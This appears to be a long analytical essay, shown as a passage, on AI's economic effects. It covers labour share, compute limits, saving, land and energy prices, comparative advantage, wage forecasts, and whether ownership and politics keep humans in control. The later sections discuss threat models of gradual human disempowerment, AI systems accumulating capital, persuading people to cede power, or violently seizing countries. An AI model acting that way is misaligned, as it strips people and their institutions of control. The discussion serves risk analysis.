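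*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which most tasks are links in a chain that is only as strong as its weakest part. A computer can do calculations very fast, but somebody must still decide which calculation to do. Growth then rises greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Demirer and colleagues' estimate that additional code substitutes poorly for human effort suggests that software has such weak links today. Jones's argument is about delay, and people would remain essential indefinitely only if some weak link could never be automated.

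Richer consumers might also want more of what people make. Restrepo's model uses the same function to describe output and what people want, and its constant returns mean that people want things in the same proportions as they grow richer. But Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that spending shifts towards health care, education and entertainment. Suppose an economy grows a hundredfold and people choose to spend 30% of their income on human carers, teachers and performers. Labour would then receive at least 30% of income, and wages would rise with the economy. The approver's successors would no longer be superfluous, because customers would be paying specifically for a human. Restrepo uses the example of an AI therapist to argue that few people would pay so much extra, but this is a claim about tastes, and he doesn't measure them.

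### If compute stops growing

If the supply of compute levels off, the labour share stops falling. If compute stopped growing at 1,000 units in the table, labour would still receive 9.1% of income, and a general strike would still cut output by 9.1%. Compute might also stop growing before machines had taken over all the bottlenecks, in which case workers in the remaining ones would stay scarce and well paid.

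Thompson and colleagues see several reasons for a slowdown. Annual performance gains in general-purpose microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and annual gains in performance for the price fell from 48% in the decade after 1994 to 8% in 2008–2013. These figures are now old, and graphics chips, which do most AI computing, kept improving for longer, though Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. Better algorithms have made up for much of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Thompson and colleagues expect algorithms to reach limits too, after which more computing power would require proportionately more money.

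High costs can delay automation for a long time even when a machine can do the job. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer-vision systems, which recognise what is in an image. The study estimates that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades in tasks these systems could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Restrepo's long-run result still holds if compute eventually grows, but the transition matters more because it may last longer than anyone's working life.

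### If falling wages reduce saving

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but somebody has to pay for chips and data centres out of savings. If people save mostly from their wages, automation could undermine the investment that pays for it. Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* explains how this happens in *Robots Are Us*, a model he built with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs.

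In the model, people work when young, live on their savings when old, and leave nothing to their children. Output comes from code and from capital such as machinery. Young people become either coders or priests, with priests representing workers whose services only humans can provide. Then an invention makes code last longer or do more. Code becomes more valuable, so coders' wages rise and some priests take up programming. Higher wages lead to more saving, more capital and several years of growth.

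The stock of durable code keeps growing, and demand for new code falls. Young coders compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Their wages fall, so they save less. The old spend their capital before they die, and the next generation replaces only part of it. If capital shrinks far enough, output ends up lower than it was before the invention despite the better code, an outcome economists call immiserating growth.

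In a simplified model where output is √(code × capital), doubling the stock of code raises output unless capital falls by half or more. Suppose code and capital both start at 100, so output is also 100. If code doubles to 200 and capital stays at 100, output rises to 141. If lower saving reduces capital to 50, output returns to 100, and if capital falls to 40, output drops to 89.

Because there would be less capital and output, machines would dominate the economy less than in Restrepo's model. In Kotlikoff's account, more young people go back to working as priests, a job that only humans can do. People would be less superfluous than in a booming economy, but poorer.

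The result depends heavily on who saves. Kotlikoff argues that most economists get more optimistic results because they model families as if they lived forever and cared about their descendants. Such families share the gains from automation with the young through inheritance. He considers such widespread generosity unrealistic. Even without it, investment could hold up if firms and wealthy owners reinvest most of what their machines earn, because the supply of capital would no longer depend on young people's wages. Kotlikoff also reports that one journal after another rejected *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural.

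The direction of the effect remains uncertain in later models. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes an unfavourable baseline, but also a case in which automation raises output, consumption and the capital stock. In that case, productivity gains are larger, technology complements highly skilled workers, and less existing capital becomes obsolete. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds. Households that live from one pay cheque to the next suffer substantial losses in the model.

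Spending could fail as well as saving. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an economy in which most people cannot afford what machines produce, while those with money already have all they want. Firms then cut production and investment. This happens only if the owners of compute run out of things to buy, but they might spend without limit on more compute or on influence over other people.

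If either saving or demand fell, humans who had become unnecessary would not live well, for economic reasons alone. Restrepo's model also leaves out a fixed supply of land and any struggle for power. Thompson and colleagues warn that extreme wealth could give the shareholders of AI companies enough political influence to stop paying workers the value of what they contribute.

### What current data can show

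Employment figures are a poor measure of whether workers are superfluous, though they can show where machines are replacing people. An economy full of superfluous workers could have no unemployment. In Restrepo's model, everyone who wants a job has one, even when the labour share is 0.01%. Unemployment can also rise sharply in a recession while the economy still depends on its workers.

The labour share is a closer measure, because in the model it equals the share of output that would disappear if everybody stopped working. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year and the US labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The labour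 share would still be far above the 1% at which nobody would miss human work, and total labour income would fall only if the economy grew by less than a third over the same period.

A falling labour share has other possible causes. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes a decline across industrialised countries, which economists have attributed to factors including changes in market structure and population changes such as ageing. It estimates that further automation would lower the share while raising average wages, although inequality could grow and wages could fall in some sectors. In today's economy, the 40% that goes to capital also pays for buildings and machines that are useless without workers. The labour share equals the share of output lost in a strike only after people and machines have become interchangeable.

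We may therefore learn more from labour's share of new income than from its share of all income. Swedroe's *AI Is Growing the Pie* summarises a study by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis that covers nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024. They found that industries more exposed to AI produced more and employed more people, but where AI could do tasks without human help, employment did not change significantly and total pay fell. Labour received only about 29% of the additional output that they attribute to AI, about half its usual share. At the end of Restrepo's transition, labour would receive none of the additional output.

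The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Total employment at the firms studied had risen by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI had risen by about 4%, so the paper found no sign of widespread displacement.

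Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

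Some of the data suggest that AI is partly responsible. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where they use it to support their own work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging in some respects before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the ADP records do.

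Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not mean young people had become superfluous. Firms may be able to do without beginners this year because experienced staff can use AI to do the beginners' work. But those staff were once beginners too, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that experienced workers do best in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If machines cannot supply that knowledge before today's experts retire, firms will be short of people who have it, and those people will be a bottleneck in the economist's sense.

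If wages followed the price of compute, that would be a more direct sign that workers had become superfluous. Once machines can do a worker's most demanding task, her employer will pay her no more than a machine would cost, so her pay falls as machines get cheaper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have so far adjusted the number of young people they employ rather than their base pay. Johnston and Makridis find that total pay fell without a clear fall in employment, which suggests that firms adjusted pay instead, but their data end in 2024 and cover whole industries rather than workers of a particular age.

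## The view that humans are priced out of land and energy

On this view, people can lose their food and homes even if they slow nothing down and nobody wishes them harm, because machines make more profitable use of the land and energy that keep people alive. Landowners rent their fields to the highest bidder, power companies sell to the customers who pay most, and eventually some people cannot afford to live. Restrepo's superfluous workers still earn a wage, but whether they could live on it depends on what land and energy cost.

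Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his book *Robot* (1999) that superior robots would displace humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who could not pay for necessities would die out. Moravec compares this to what happened after the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, when placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials of the south in only a few thousand years. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quotes Moravec's central passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*.

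Moravec concedes that real markets are not completely free, since governments collect taxes. He thinks taxes on robot labour could support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". In his synopsis of the book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he writes that humanity can probably arrange a comfortable retirement before it fades away. This does not alarm him much, because he regards the machines as humanity's children. His comparison of humans to marsupials is the weakest part of his argument, since marsupials could not own the land they lived on or tax the newcomers.

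Moravec's earlier essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) imagines robots running food production and manufacturing while almost all humans work to amuse other humans. Entertainers can buy food today because farm and factory workers spend their wages on entertainment. Robots would not buy entertainment, so money would pile up in the automated industries. Food would become very cheap, but people's incomes would fall even faster, and in the extreme case robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could buy. People are priced out whenever their income drops below the cost of their upkeep, whether because that cost rises or because their income falls.

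In the same essay, Moravec predicts that automated firms will move to cheaper sites that humans find too hot, too cold, too dry or too remote. This could reduce competition for land, since a data centre in a desert doesn't displace a wheat field, but only while there are still empty sites to build on.

### Outbidding and the decay of supply chains

Kulveit and colleagues describe pricing humans out of land and energy as a route to absolute disempowerment. If machines get more value out of an acre or a kilowatt-hour than people do, its owner gains by switching it from human to machine use. Other things might still be abundant. Because machine thinking would be cheap, people who struggled to pay for food might have engaging virtual worlds and drugs that kept them in a pleasant state of mind.

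Kulveit and colleagues also think markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need. Suppose a region's food distribution network costs $100 million a year to run, however many customers it has. With a million customers, each pays $100. If only 10,000 could still afford to buy, each would have to pay $10,000, and the network would probably close. A customer whose income had not changed would lose her food supply because her neighbours had lost their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think prices would first rise for goods that take many resources to make, and some necessities would later become effectively unavailable.

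They attribute the decay of supply chains to people's shrinking share of spending, but a smaller share is not enough to cause it. If eight billion people each had $10,000 a year to spend, their $80 trillion market would be worth supplying even if machines spent a hundred times as much. Suppliers would leave only if people's spending fell in absolute terms, or if the same land, lorries and power could earn more elsewhere. The decay would therefore make outbidding worse, but it is unlikely to begin unless machines are already outbidding people for these resources.

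Duvenaud doesn't expect humans to be priced out of land or energy soon. He told Wiblin that the early period will probably look very good for the average person, because almost all goods and services will get cheaper. People might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. The "scary phase" comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource becomes scarce again. He has no firm opinion on whether this will be land, power or something else. He calls the limit "Malthusian-ish", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until the available resources can only just support it.

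When use of a resource keeps doubling, it can run out with little warning. Suppose machines use a thousandth of some resource today and their use doubles every two years. After ten years they use about 3% of it, and people have hardly noticed. After another ten years they would need all of it. More efficient machines would postpone that date, but they would also produce more on each square kilometre. As Wiblin points out in the interview, this increases what society gives up by leaving land to humans.

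Markets have diverted necessities from people before. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) gives two examples. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, farmers grew cash crops for distant buyers, and historians think this worsened a famine that killed millions. Governments could have allocated the water or the land differently, so both examples are evidence about politics as well as prices.

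### When prices outrun income

Suppose a household has a fixed income of $50,000 a year and its necessities cost $2,000. If their price rises by 30% a year, they cost about $27,600 after ten years and take up the whole income after just over 12. In general, the number of years until necessities absorb all income is

years = ln(income / cost) / ln((1 + p)/(1 + g))

where p is the yearly rise in the price of necessities and g is the yearly growth of income. The 30% is only an illustration. At 3% a year, the same household would last 109 years.

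| Yearly growth of income | Years until necessities costing $2,000 absorb an income of $50,000, if their price rises 30% a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.3 |
| 10% | 19.3 |
| 20% | 40.2 |
| 25% | 82.1 |
| 30% | never |

A high starting income helps surprisingly little. A household with a fixed income of $500,000 could afford necessities for about 21 years, less than nine years longer than a household with $50,000. Income has to keep pace with the price of necessities. If the $50,000 came from assets whose returns rose by 30% a year, necessities would always take 4% of the household's income.

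The obvious assets to own are the ones becoming scarce. A family that rents its acre must match what a data-centre operator would pay, but an owner gets richer as the operator's offer rises. Market prices cannot force owners out, although taxes might. If the acre could earn $1 million a year in rent, it might sell for $20 million, and a 1% property tax would then cost the family $200,000 a year. If they paid it by selling part of the land, they would lose the acre gradually.

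People without land would have to choose investments that keep up with its price. Kulveit and colleagues warn that financial markets might become too fast and complex for humans to take part in. Savers would then have to rely on AI systems to invest for them, or hold a broad mix of assets and hope that its value rises as quickly as the cost of food.

### The case that people keep well-paid work

Some economists reply that people will always have something to sell. Their argument relies on Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which a worker who is worse at everything can still specialise in whatever she is least bad at.

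Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 10 meals or 20 circuit designs, while a person can make 2 meals or 1 design. Both work for ten hours, and together they must make 20 meals. If the machine makes the meals, it spends two hours cooking and makes 160 designs in the other eight, while the person makes 10 designs, for a total of 170. If the person makes the meals, she needs all ten hours, and the machine makes 200 designs. The second arrangement produces 30 more designs, even though the machine cooks five times as fast as the person.

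The machine could make 2 designs in the six minutes it takes to cook a meal, so its owner will trade up to 2 designs for each meal. The person can therefore earn up to 4 designs an hour by cooking, compared with the 1 she could make herself.

Smith applies this reasoning to medicine with an example in which a gigaflop of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor provides an appointment worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for a $1,000 appointment, so the human sees the patient. Smith adds that an economy transformed by AI would be so rich that customers might readily pay $2,000 for an appointment or $300 for a haircut. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly argues that people will stay in work because they are limited by time, whereas AI is limited by compute.

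Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that no amount of compute would be enough, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for it, so its opportunity cost keeps rising. His example supports him if AI improves evenly. If AI became 20 times as efficient at both medicine and engineering, and extra engineering stayed as valuable, an appointment would still use compute that could produce $2,000 worth of engineering. But if only medical AI improved, the human doctor would lose her patients once an appointment took less than 0.4 gigaflops, because the AI's $1,000 appointment would then use compute that could produce less than $800 worth of engineering. She would also lose them if society had all the engineering it wanted.

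Even where people keep their jobs, the pay may be poor. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that the theory of comparative advantage does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Hundreds of millions of people go hungry today, although each has a comparative advantage in something.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a direct reply to Smith, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in conditions very different from those it was made for. One assumption is that an employer gives up nothing but the worker's pay. If the machine has to spend 15 minutes checking each hour of the cook's work, its owner loses 5 designs to gain meals worth 4 designs, and would not employ her even for free. A person can therefore have a comparative advantage and still be unemployable if employing her delays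 the machine enough.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

The cook's example includes her hours but not the land and energy that keep her alive. If that land and energy could run a second machine instead, the two machines would have 20 hours between them. They would spend two on the meals and use the other 18 to make 360 designs.

| Arrangement over ten hours | Meals | Designs |
|---|---|---|
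| Machine cooks, person designs | 20 | 170 |
| Person cooks, machine designs | 20 | 200 |
| Second machine replaces the person | 20 | 360 |

Trading with the person yields 30 more designs than not trading, but replacing her yields another 160. She makes 2 meals an hour on resources that could run a machine making 10. She could pay a landlord at most 2 meals an hour in rent, which would leave her nothing to eat. The machine's operator could pay up to 10, minus the cost of the machine. The landlord will prefer the operator unless the machine costs more than 8 meals an hour.

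Expensive machines therefore protect people. If chips are so scarce that there is no second machine, her land has no better use and she keeps it. Smith writes that comparative advantage preserves well-paid work when AI faces a limit that humans don't, such as the supply of compute. Energy is not such a limit, because people need it too. He writes that if anyone could make more compute simply by adding energy, starving people to produce more AI could make economic sense.

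Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little over time, so he concludes that chips have bottlenecks of their own. But the supply of compute has grown quickly despite the rising cost of factories, and if the limit on chips keeps rising, it will delay the competition for energy without preventing it. In his 2026 preface, Smith describes the economic danger of AI as the risk that it will take too much land and energy, and he favours laws that restrict how much data centres can use. He and Moravec therefore disagree more about whether governments would allow this outcome than about whether an unrestricted market could produce it.

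Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes the same point about replacement more bluntly in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He works through an example in which two countries trade hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive country five in 50, but the calculation assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans did not always get richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the labour of the people living there "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

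*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts these statements but warns that they may confuse readers about what Ricardo's principle covers. In Ricardo's example, without trade, England needs 220 hours of work to produce one unit of cloth and one of wine, and Portugal needs 170. Both countries already produce and consume, and the principle addresses whether they would do better by trading, not whether one of them would do better still by taking over the other's territory.

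### Horses

Horses are the usual example of workers displaced by a better machine. *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses why comparative advantage did not save them. It quotes an account of how the internal combustion engine, and especially the tractor, reduced the need for draught horses in the twentieth century. Owners sold many for slaughter, and several breeds declined significantly.

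Horses disappeared because their work was no longer worth the cost of their stables and grooms. Urban land for stables had become scarce, as had the time people spent raising and looking after horses. Feed had not become too expensive, and Smith notes that calories became cheaper over the period. Humans, too, could be priced out by a resource other than food, since cheap food would not save someone who could not pay for a place to live.

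*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) responds to readers who raised the example of horses against his earlier claim that human labour would keep its value. The discussion of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* lists several differences between horses and people. Engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for humans. New technology and capital make human workers more productive, but horses cannot use either. People also own the AI systems, so they will spend the gains on things that other people can produce.

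How much these differences help depends on how capable AI becomes. If a machine can do everything a person does, it can also use the new tools, and the person's ability to learn is no longer an advantage. Even then, AI might be an imperfect substitute, but only in work where customers prefer a human. Ownership is a more durable difference, because people, unlike horses, can hold shares in the companies whose machines replace them. But it doesn't protect people who have only their labour to sell.

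A horse's owner also decided whether it lived or bred, by comparing what it earned with what it cost to keep. Humans who own themselves and can live on savings or support from others do not have to earn their upkeep. The analogy is therefore a better guide to what human labour might be worth than to what would happen to humans.

### Wages below subsistence

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, published the most explicit forecast of human wages under these conditions. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, including physical ones.

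His argument starts from a standard production function,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour (including AGI workers), K is capital and W is land, or any other essential resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage is the output that one more worker adds, which is aY/L.

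Barnett worries that, in the short run, AGI workers could multiply faster than the factories, roads and other capital they use. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. If a is 0.6 and labour grows tenfold while nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. But AGI could also speed up construction and research, so capital and technology would grow too. Barnett thinks these gains could plausibly keep wages stable or even raise them for many years.

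In the long run, he expects land to be the limit. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of m while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by m^(−c).

| Growth in labour and capital (m) | Wage if c = 0.1 | Wage if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 79% of the original | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 times | 25% | 1.6% |

Korinek estimates that workers in the industrial age earn about 20 times subsistence, so wages would have to fall to 5% of their present level to reach subsistence. With c at 0.3, this would take growth of about 22,000 times, or a little over 14 doublings. With c at 0.1, it would take about 43 doublings. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how important fixed resources are to production, which Barnett does not estimate.

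Better technology can offset the decline in wages. With c at 0.1, wages hold steady through a thousandfold expansion if technology doubles output from the same inputs. But technology doesn't change how much land an hour's wage can rent. The wage divided by the rent on a unit of land is aW/(cL), which doesn't include the technology term A. After a thousandfold expansion, an hour of work therefore rents a thousandth as much land as before. Technology then helps people survive only by letting them live on less land, for example through higher crop yields or taller buildings.

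Barnett argues that technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is good evidence that a limit exists but weak evidence about when progress will slow, and he believes the limit is still far off. His odds for the next 20 and 100 years are guesses about whether innovation will keep pace with the growth of the AGI workforce, and he does not derive them from the model.

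On this view, wages might also fall below subsistence. In an economy of humans only, wages below subsistence cause workers to starve, which shrinks the supply of labour until wages recover. If AGI can do all the work, the deaths of human workers would barely change the supply of labour. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AGI worker. Barnett expects that to be lower than the cost of keeping a human alive, because machines do not tire and humans did not evolve for modern work.

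### Where these forecasts differ from Restrepo's

Barnett and Restrepo differ over the exponent c in Barnett's formula. Restrepo's economy doubles its output when labour and compute double, without needing more land, which corresponds to a c of zero. In that case m^(−c) equals 1 for any m, so wages stay constant however many machines there are. If c is above zero, wages fall as machines are added unless technology keeps improving. Both could be right at different times, because land has little effect on wages while it is plentiful.

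In the earlier example of farming and power generation, total wages rose from 50 to 500 when machines could do half of the work, then fell back to 50 when they could do all of it. By then the effective workforce had grown 101-fold. If land also entered production, with c at 0.3, wages would end at about a quarter of their starting level. Restrepo's guarantee that workers end up no worse off would then fail, as he acknowledges it does when land is scarce.

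Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* differs less fundamentally from Restrepo's paper. It follows wages along the path to full automation, where they can rise for a long time and then fall steeply. Such a fall would not contradict Restrepo, because his guarantee concerns only the end of that path. The fall can happen whenever investment lags behind automation, even without a shortage of land.

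Rising wages over the next decade would therefore fit all of these accounts. A steady fall in how much land and energy people can buy with an hour's wages would be more informative, because it would suggest that fixed resources had begun to matter in the way Barnett expects.

Barnett limits his forecast to wages and remains broadly optimistic about human welfare. People whose wages could not feed them might still live comfortably on investments, government support and charity. But he does not rule out expropriation or violent revolution, and people who lost their wealth that way could not earn it back on wages below subsistence.

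## The view that ownership and politics keep humans in control

On this view, people can do without wages because they will own the machines and make the laws. In their interview, Wiblin put to Duvenaud the argument that if humans own and operate all the AI systems, the income from those systems goes to humans, who become richer and in a sense "more empowered than ever before". For example, the bank's former approver doesn't need a job if she holds enough shares in the bank.

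### Where the income would go

Tom Davidson, an AI risk researcher, develops this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He agrees that humans will stop earning wages but doubts that humanity's share of income will fall as a result. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income is capital income, such as rent, interest and profit, and it goes to the owners of capital. In the earlier example of relative disempowerment, the economy grew to 10,000 and humans received 500. By Davidson's argument, the other 9,500 would also go to humans if they own the data centres, factories and power stations.

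Governments might let AI systems earn and keep money, but Davidson expects them to save very little. Anyone can run another copy of an AI worker, so competition would push AI workers' pay down towards the cost of running them. If AI workers earn 6,000 of the 10,000 and spend 5,900 on chips and electricity to keep running, they have 100 left to spend as they choose, while human owners have 4,000. Davidson adds that if AI workers earned much more than their running costs, governments could tax them at over 50% and give the money to people.

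One reader objected that this argument would also imply that monkeys have nothing to fear from humans, as long as humans breed until they live at subsistence. Davidson answered that the human economy makes nothing for monkeys, whereas AI workers would make things for humans with money to spend. Another objection was that some AI systems would earn more than their running costs, as some firms do despite competition. Davidson accepted this but thinks most would earn close to their running costs.

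Davidson expects AI systems to make nearly all decisions. He welcomes this if the systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue what people want, because humans are often selfish and incompetent and better judges could give people more of what they want. He suggests that leaving decisions to humans in such a world would be like letting a ten-year-old make the big choices. He thinks people would keep control through a combination of wealth, formal positions of power and truthful AI advisers.

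He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned. They are few enough to negotiate, they deal with each other repeatedly, and their advisers would warn them. He guesses that aligned AI leaving all humans disempowered is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

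This argument defends only some humans' control. Davidson writes that only a small fraction of people will own enough capital to earn a significant income from it, and that economic power would become much more concentrated. Everyone else would depend on political decisions to give them a share of the capital or to tax its owners.

### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022.

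If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest national figure recorded for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a home's value comes from the building and its nearness to other people. Few homeowners would get rich because a data-centre operator wanted their land, at least until land became scarce almost everywhere.

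Ordinary savers may have no access to the most valuable new companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to technology that outsiders find hard to value, because small investors, who can't inspect a firm, then offer less for its shares than large investors who can. A commenter on Davidson's notes wrote that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson replied that such legal limits would concentrate wealth among the people with access and reduce the economic influence of other people and of AI systems.

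Differences in saving would widen the gap. Today, a worker who already has two hammers gains little from a third, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. This partly corrects inequality, but the correction stops once machines can use the hammers. Suppose one family owns ten times as much as another, and after spending, the richer family's wealth grows by 20% a year and the poorer family's by 15%. After fifty years, the richer family owns 84 times as much as the poorer one. The poorer family is over 1,000 times as rich as it was, so it lives very comfortably, but its share of influence has shrunk.

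Davidson's case is weaker if the law lets AI systems own property. Suppose they start with 1% of all capital. If their capital grows by 20% a year because they save nearly everything, while humans' capital grows by 15%, then by the same arithmetic they own half of the total after about 108 years. Humans therefore keep most of the wealth only if AI wages stay near running costs, governments tax AI savings, or the law refuses AI systems the right to own property. Davidson sees no competitive reason to grant that right, since a human can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible and then leave it alone. Without strong evidence that AI systems were deeply aligned, he would want a human to ultimately own any company they ran.

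Families and countries without capital would struggle to catch up. A poor country can now grow quickly by importing machines for its underemployed workers, but that advantage disappears when machines need no workers. Natural resources would help only a little, because they earn about 5% of global income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. A family that spent its fortune could probably never earn it back.

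Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In some respects it would be easier to justify than today's taxes, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and people regard inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings. But owners can move capital abroad by building their next factory there. If two countries start with equal capital and owners reinvest all their returns in the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in a little over eight years at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. A country that attracted capital quickly enough might outgrow the rest of the world combined, leaving other countries unable to threaten it with sanctions.

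### Owners who lost their position

Duvenaud replies to Wiblin that owning everything has not always kept people in charge. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but largely missed out on the new wealth. As far as Duvenaud understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads with little room to act. He is frightened by the prospect of being the "useless head of state" of a machine economy that one doesn't understand.

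The aristocrats fell behind factory owners, who were also human. Their history suggests that people whose wealth is in houses or old companies could fall behind too, but it does not show that humans as a group would lose wealth to AI, because other humans could own the new companies. The kings are a closer comparison for humans losing power to AI, because they lost control of things they still owned in name.

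A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replying to Davidson, gives the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose line of predecessors began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they charged and could spend what they raised, but he no longer has either power. Firms and governments might likewise collect income in the name of humans who have little say in how it is used.

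Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power subtly or gradually. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, his son James II was deposed, the American colonies won a war, and the French executed Louis XVI. British monarchs then gave up most of their remaining power peacefully, having seen what happened to those who resisted. The AI equivalent would be AI systems violently seizing some countries while others surrendered, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

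The same discussion offered a gentler explanation, in which kings and aristocrats read brilliant commoners such as Voltaire and some came to agree with them. Humans might let AI writers persuade them to give up power in the same way. But wit was scarce in the eighteenth century, and AI could make it abundant. If people with 1% of the resources can produce equally engaging arguments for human control, the other side's greater spending may not matter much.

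Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. Davidson's critics argue that people would rely on the state more once they lived on dividends and transfers. He asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. One critic answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer if wages have fallen below subsistence.

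They also disagree about whom a government's AI systems would serve. If the systems serve the state as an institution, the co-author argued, officials will just sign what the systems prepare. If they serve one president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not see the danger and change the systems' goals. The dispute depends on whether the leaders of large organisations really control those organisations. Davidson assumes they mostly do, while the co-author thinks they are often closer to servants. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which humans fail to keep even a small income forever.

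### Whether states look after people they do not need

People with little capital would have to rely on their votes. Duvenaud regards liberal democracy as an aberration that spread because countries with educated, free citizens had better armies and more productive economies. If AI did the work and the fighting, citizens would become a burden on the state. He imagines 30% or 40% of people with no job and plenty of time to protest. He argues that a government that tolerated this much agitation would collapse, so even democratic governments would restrict civil liberties. They could do so because they would no longer need people to move around freely and go to work.

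Duvenaud also expects citizens to become less tolerant of each other. People who create their own wealth can succeed without making others poorer, but when everyone lives on a fixed universal basic income, each group gains by arguing that another deserves less. He admits that this argument is not decisive, since people could also campaign together for a larger total.

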